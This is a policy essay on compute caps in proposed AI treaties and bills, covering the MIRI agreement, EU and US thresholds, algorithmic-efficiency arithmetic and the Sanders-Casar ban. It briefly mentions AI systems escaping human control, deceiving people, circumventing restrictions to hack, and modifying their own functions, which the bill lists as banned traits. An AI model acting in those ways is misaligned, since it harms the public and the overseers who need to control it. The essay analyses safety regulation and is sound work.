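MIRI also posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, where one reader noted that 10^24 is far below the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 in California's SB 53. The reader wanted the proposal to succeed, but warned that opponents could say regulators don't even consider such models to be frontier models. The reader also suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility instead of safety. One of the researchers replied that the post was meant to add safety analysis, and hoped that current regulators would find it useful too.

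The comparison is more a political problem for MIRI than a flaw in its argument, because those thresholds trigger extra duties rather than a ban.

Another reader thought that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours of work for one H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and argued that no plan should depend on a limit that low because nobody could enforce it. In the agreement, MIRI similarly concedes that its plan would not withstand the success of an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods. This objection is a reason not to keep lowering the cap, since a ban on runs that inspectors can't find adds little protection. Sixteen unmonitored chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so the lowest enforceable cap is probably between 10^23 and 10^24.

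A third critic thought the 16-chip limit was too low. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. Matching them would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at half of their 16-bit speed. The critic suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would need around 50 years to match those runs even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. A co-author replied that they disagreed mainly because the critic wanted to prevent runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the agreement aims to prevent runs of 10^24. With 64 chips, a run could reach MIRI's cap in six months. Another commenter pointed out that algorithms had improved by far more than tenfold in the past 50 years.

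Some safety researchers object to any cap below the frontier. They think developers could control AIs somewhat stronger than today's and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. They also want to run experiments on the strongest models that are reasonably safe, which a cap of 10^24 would prevent. One defender of the agreement replied that researchers could ask the international body for more compute, and Article IV allows exceptions for safety evaluations. An exception for building stronger AIs to do research would be much harder to justify, since automated AI research is one of the abilities the agreement is meant to prevent.

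MIRI calls the plan to rely on such AIs an irresponsible gamble, because early human-level systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be under human control. Critics could reply that MIRI is also gambling by assuming 10^24 is low enough. But if the critics overestimate what they can control, they may find out only after training the model. If MIRI's cap is too low, the world loses years of useful AI and some safety research, but governments can still raise the cap.

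## Do the numbers still mark what they were chosen to mark?

Most of the numbers no longer mark what they were chosen to mark. Drafters picked them between 2023 and 2025 by looking at the models of the day. PauseAI, and probably Bilge, used GPT-4 as the reference point, the White House used the gap just above it, and Aguirre used the largest training run anyone had done by then. Since then, developers have learned to reach the same ability with much less compute, and they have also trained far larger models. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models than it did when it was chosen. MIRI's 10^24 has held up best, mainly because it is recent and its researchers allowed for a year or two of progress.

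### What a model like GPT-4 takes in December 2026

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 3.75 years ago. Starting from Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, the sum is

2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 3^3.75 = 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

This amount of computation is below every limit that would apply to everyone: the 10^24 FLOP of Miotti and Wasil's treaty and of MIRI's agreement, TAISC's upper limit of 2.5 × 10^25, and Aguirre's 10^27. Of the caps on new training runs, only TAISC's 10^23 for companies is lower. At Heim and Koessler's price, the computation would cost about $240,000. The 16 H100s that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored could do it in about eight months if they run as fast as MIRI assumes.

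The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong by a factor of 3, the result could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^23 to 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, gives 1.8 × 10^23. The calculation also assumes that a developer has the best current methods, although companies keep some of theirs secret. Ho and colleagues measured how well models up to 2023 predict text, so applying their rate to exam scores or coding in 2026 is an extrapolation.

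The rate matters most. The table repeats the sum with rates that have come up in the debate over caps.

| Fall in compute per year | Where the rate comes from | FLOP to match GPT-4, December 2026 | Falls below 10^24 in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | a cautious round figure | 1.6 × 10^24 | August 2027 |
| 2.5-fold | image recognition study cited by Aguirre | 6.8 × 10^23 | July 2026 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.4 × 10^23 | December 2025 |
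| 16-fold | low end of MIRI's 2025 estimate | 6.4 × 10^20 | April 2024 |

The last row is hard to believe. A run of 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP could train a billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the text SemiAnalysis reported for GPT-4. MIRI's estimate concerns how quickly developers catch up with a recent model, and this table applies it to almost four years. The estimate is better evidence about the first year or so after a new model appears.

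DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, provides a check on the threefold rate. MIRI estimates that training it took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen threefold a year, it would have been 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP that month. Since V3 was stronger than the original GPT-4, the true rate over that period was probably somewhat higher.

Progress may also have sped up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Its measure is broader than compute efficiency, because models also improve when a company spends more on them. But if efficiency did improve ninefold in the past year, which is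 the threefold rate applied twice, matching GPT-4 would take 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above TAISC's limit for companies.

By the same arithmetic, the caps have loosened. A run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out, three times the compute used to train GPT-4. Miotti and Wasil wanted to stop companies well short of GPT-4. If their treaty had taken effect in November 2023, its first three yearly reviews would have had to cut the cap to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to keep it equally strict.

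The meaning of MIRI's cap has changed much less. On the threefold estimate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP thirteen months after the cap's publication matches what 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP could do in November 2025, which is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. MIRI considered models at that level safe, so the cap still serves its purpose. If negotiators took another year or two to sign, they would need to recalculate it.

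### More models above every line

The compute needed for older abilities fell, but the largest training runs kept growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, reports from Epoch's data that there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, up from eight the previous August, and that two publicly available models had passed 10^26. The paper forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81.

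On these figures, the two government thresholds no longer mark what they were chosen to mark. The European threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models, but dozens of models had passed it by 2025. The American threshold was meant to separate existing models from the next generation, which has since arrived.

In 2025, Aguirre chose a cap of 10^27 FLOP because it exceeded every existing run, but this may also no longer be true. One of MIRI's critics put the largest runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26, and Kumar and Manning report that training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest run would double within six months and would have reached 10^27 by some point in 2026. If so, adopting Aguirre's cap now would forbid models as large as some that already exist.

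Kumar and Manning's forecast rests on a few steps that are open to question. They first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 6.3-fold, from past training runs, and 3.4-fold, from an analysis of chip supply and investment. They give the lower rate three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide that share among large and small models in the proportions that developers chose between 2017 and 2023.

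Epoch's database probably makes the forecast too low, because it lists only notable models, such as those that cost over a million dollars to train or have over a million monthly users. The undercount should be worst for models far below the frontier. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the data are thinnest near the level where two of the treaty drafts put their caps. The number of models a law would cover could also differ from the forecast. European rules do not apply to a model sold only in China, but they may apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast leaves out.

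### A line that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also count the models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. They expect 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. This count hardly changes from year to year, unlike the number of models above a fixed FLOP threshold.

The reason is how developers divide their compute. When the models of a given year are sorted into tenfold bands, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and 10^26 to 10^27, the historical data show that each band took roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below. Each model in it also took about ten times as much, so the bands hold similar numbers of models. If each band gains 15 models a year, then 15 new models cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP each year when the largest run is 10^26. When the largest run reaches 10^28, three bands lie above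 the threshold and 45 models cross it each year, while the top band still contains 15.

A regulator with a fixed staff could plan its work around a threshold that moves with the largest training run, and Erben and colleagues recommended a moving threshold to the EU for similar reasons. In 2023 the largest run in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the largest run were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

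A ban can't have a threshold that keeps rising with the largest training run. If governments forbade runs larger than a tenth of the record, nobody could legally set a new record, so the threshold would become a fixed cap based on the largest run before the ban. Companies that expected such a ban would have a reason to train larger models before it began.

### What the operations leave out

A model's total training compute has also become a worse guide to its ability. According to Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model released in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra used a year earlier. Epoch adds models to its database some months late, so the 2024 figure may be incomplete. MIRI placed gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, near the frontier in 2025, when the largest training runs used about a hundred times as much.

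Training after the main run partly explains why a model's FLOP total can understate its capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and the most they had seen for a language model was about 14%. If a developer pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, another 1% would bring the total to about 9.1 × 10^23, still under a cap of 10^24, but the finished model might perform like one pre-trained with 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

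That comparison slightly overstates the problem, because GPT-4 had fine-tuning too. A cap set by reference to finished models already allows for the enhancements of the time. Enhancements that developers discover later, such as the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, loosen the cap. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, the middle of the range Epoch found, a developer that used 10^22 FLOP on it in January would use 10^24 by September. A count of pre-training alone would include none of this compute.

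Training totals leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions, which can now be large. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they reply, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. At two operations per active parameter, and with the roughly 280 billion active parameters implied by the SemiAnalysis account, GPT-4 would need about 5.6 × 10^11 operations per token. (The leaked figure of 560 trillion that Aguirre cites is a thousand times higher, probably because of a unit error.) If a model of that size wrote 10,000 tokens per answer, a billion answers would take 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is the only cap in these proposals aimed at this kind of use, and it would let such a model finish all billion answers in 16 hours.

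Distillation undermines some caps more than others. Miotti and Wasil would have outlawed the use of models above their cap, so developers could not have legally distilled from them. MIRI's agreement keeps existing models legal, including the largest. A developer could use just under 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the output of one that took several hundred times as much, unless the inspectors left distillation off their list of approved techniques. The agreement thus relies on that list for much of what davidad and Aguirre would achieve by tracing a model's ancestry.

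### Hooker's criticism, and what it means for a ban

Sara Hooker told the Associated Press that she saw no clear scientific support for thresholds of this kind, and she made her case at length in a 2024 paper. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, she doubted that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy and that better algorithms weaken the link between a threshold and a level of risk. They say Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. In their view a threshold is only a first filter, which has to work early and with little effort. Capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute (raw operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms) are better measures, but they are hard to determine.

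Two years on, Hooker has proved right that the fixed thresholds would quickly become outdated. Heim and Koessler had already proposed updating them, upwards or downwards, as the evidence changed. Besides the reasons raised in the European debate, they would have regulators consider the number and capability of malicious actors.

This defence supports reporting rules, but it gives much less support to a ban, because a regulator that uses a threshold as a filter has a second stage of scrutiny. A harmless model that crosses the European threshold only has to undergo some tests, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that stays below it. Under a cap, nobody tests models above the threshold because nobody may train them, and a dangerous model below it is legal unless another rule covers it.

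Heim and Koessler do think regulators can base protective measures on compute alone, provided they can remove those measures later if they prove unnecessary. A compute cap is an unusual protective measure because it prevents a developer from training the model it would need to test. A developer that must guard its model's parameters against theft, by contrast, can test the model and then ask for relief. Evidence that a cap is too strict would have to come from smaller models, from an exempt laboratory like MAGIC, or from better theory, and MIRI hopes that scaling laws might eventually provide some.

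They also argue that thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. This is true if the training method stays the same. They treat algorithmic progress as a gradual change across the field rather than a way to evade the rules. That seems fair under a reporting rule, since few companies would redesign a model just to avoid paperwork. But a ban gives every company a strong reason to improve its models in ways the compute count leaves out, such as longer reasoning or distillation. MIRI is the only drafter to respond by restricting research into such methods.

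Hooker's criticism that compute is a poor measure of risk has, in one respect, less force against a training cap than against a reporting rule. A reporting rule that flags the wrong models wastes the regulator's time, and an objector can fairly ask for evidence that the flagged models are riskier. Supporters of a cap mostly claim that nobody knows where the danger starts. If compute is a poor measure of risk, it is even harder to know, which supports a larger safety margin or a different kind of limit.

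### Benchmarks and "precursor" traits

American politicians have returned to capability wording in 2026, both for a voluntary review and for an outright ban.

President Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. Forrest (2026) writes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it meets certain benchmarks, which the government had not yet developed and might keep classified. In her account, these benchmarks alone determine coverage, and she mentions no compute figure. The developer of a covered model would work with the government and selected partners to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

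In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. A test of hacking ability is a sensible way to identify such a model, which a FLOP threshold could easily miss. But the test comes after training. Anthropic released a modified version with added safeguards on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Forrest notes that action after release won't always succeed, particularly for models whose parameters are public. When benchmarks are secret, developers may also be unable to tell in advance whether a model will qualify.

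The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines capability wording with a compute threshold. Their one-page summary from 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also includes systems that someone could easily modify to have these abilities, which resembles the definition in Biden's order. Neither the summary nor the press release Sanders' office issued the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a compute figure.

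The sponsors gave a figure when they introduced the bill three weeks later. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, their section-by-section summary defines "advanced AI" as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Work on such systems would stop at once and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Stan reports no reason for the number, which matches the European threshold. The bill is thus a domestic, temporary version of the international caps that campaigners wanted, and it uses the same threshold that PauseAI did in 2024.

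The permanent prohibitions depend on capability, and they cover systems well short of superintelligence. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

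These traits cover what a FLOP count misses. A model distilled with 3 × 10^23 operations would fall outside the pause, but the ban would still apply if the model could design a nerve agent. The list doesn't become less strict as algorithms improve, and it describes the dangers more directly than a number of operations can.

It is hard to tell when a system has one of the traits. In Reason, Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell, whatever their training compute. Schlangen thinks people could argue over whether the speed-up METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, though he adds that "automate" needs no such qualifier. The vagueness matters because individuals could face up to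 20 years in prison, and the law would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A developer can tell before a run whether it will exceed 10^25 operations, but it may learn that the model can deceive people only after building it, when it would already have broken the law.

The bill would also direct the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements. Roll Call describes the aim of those agreements as a ban on superintelligence. That is again a capability, so negotiators would still have to decide whether to include a FLOP figure.
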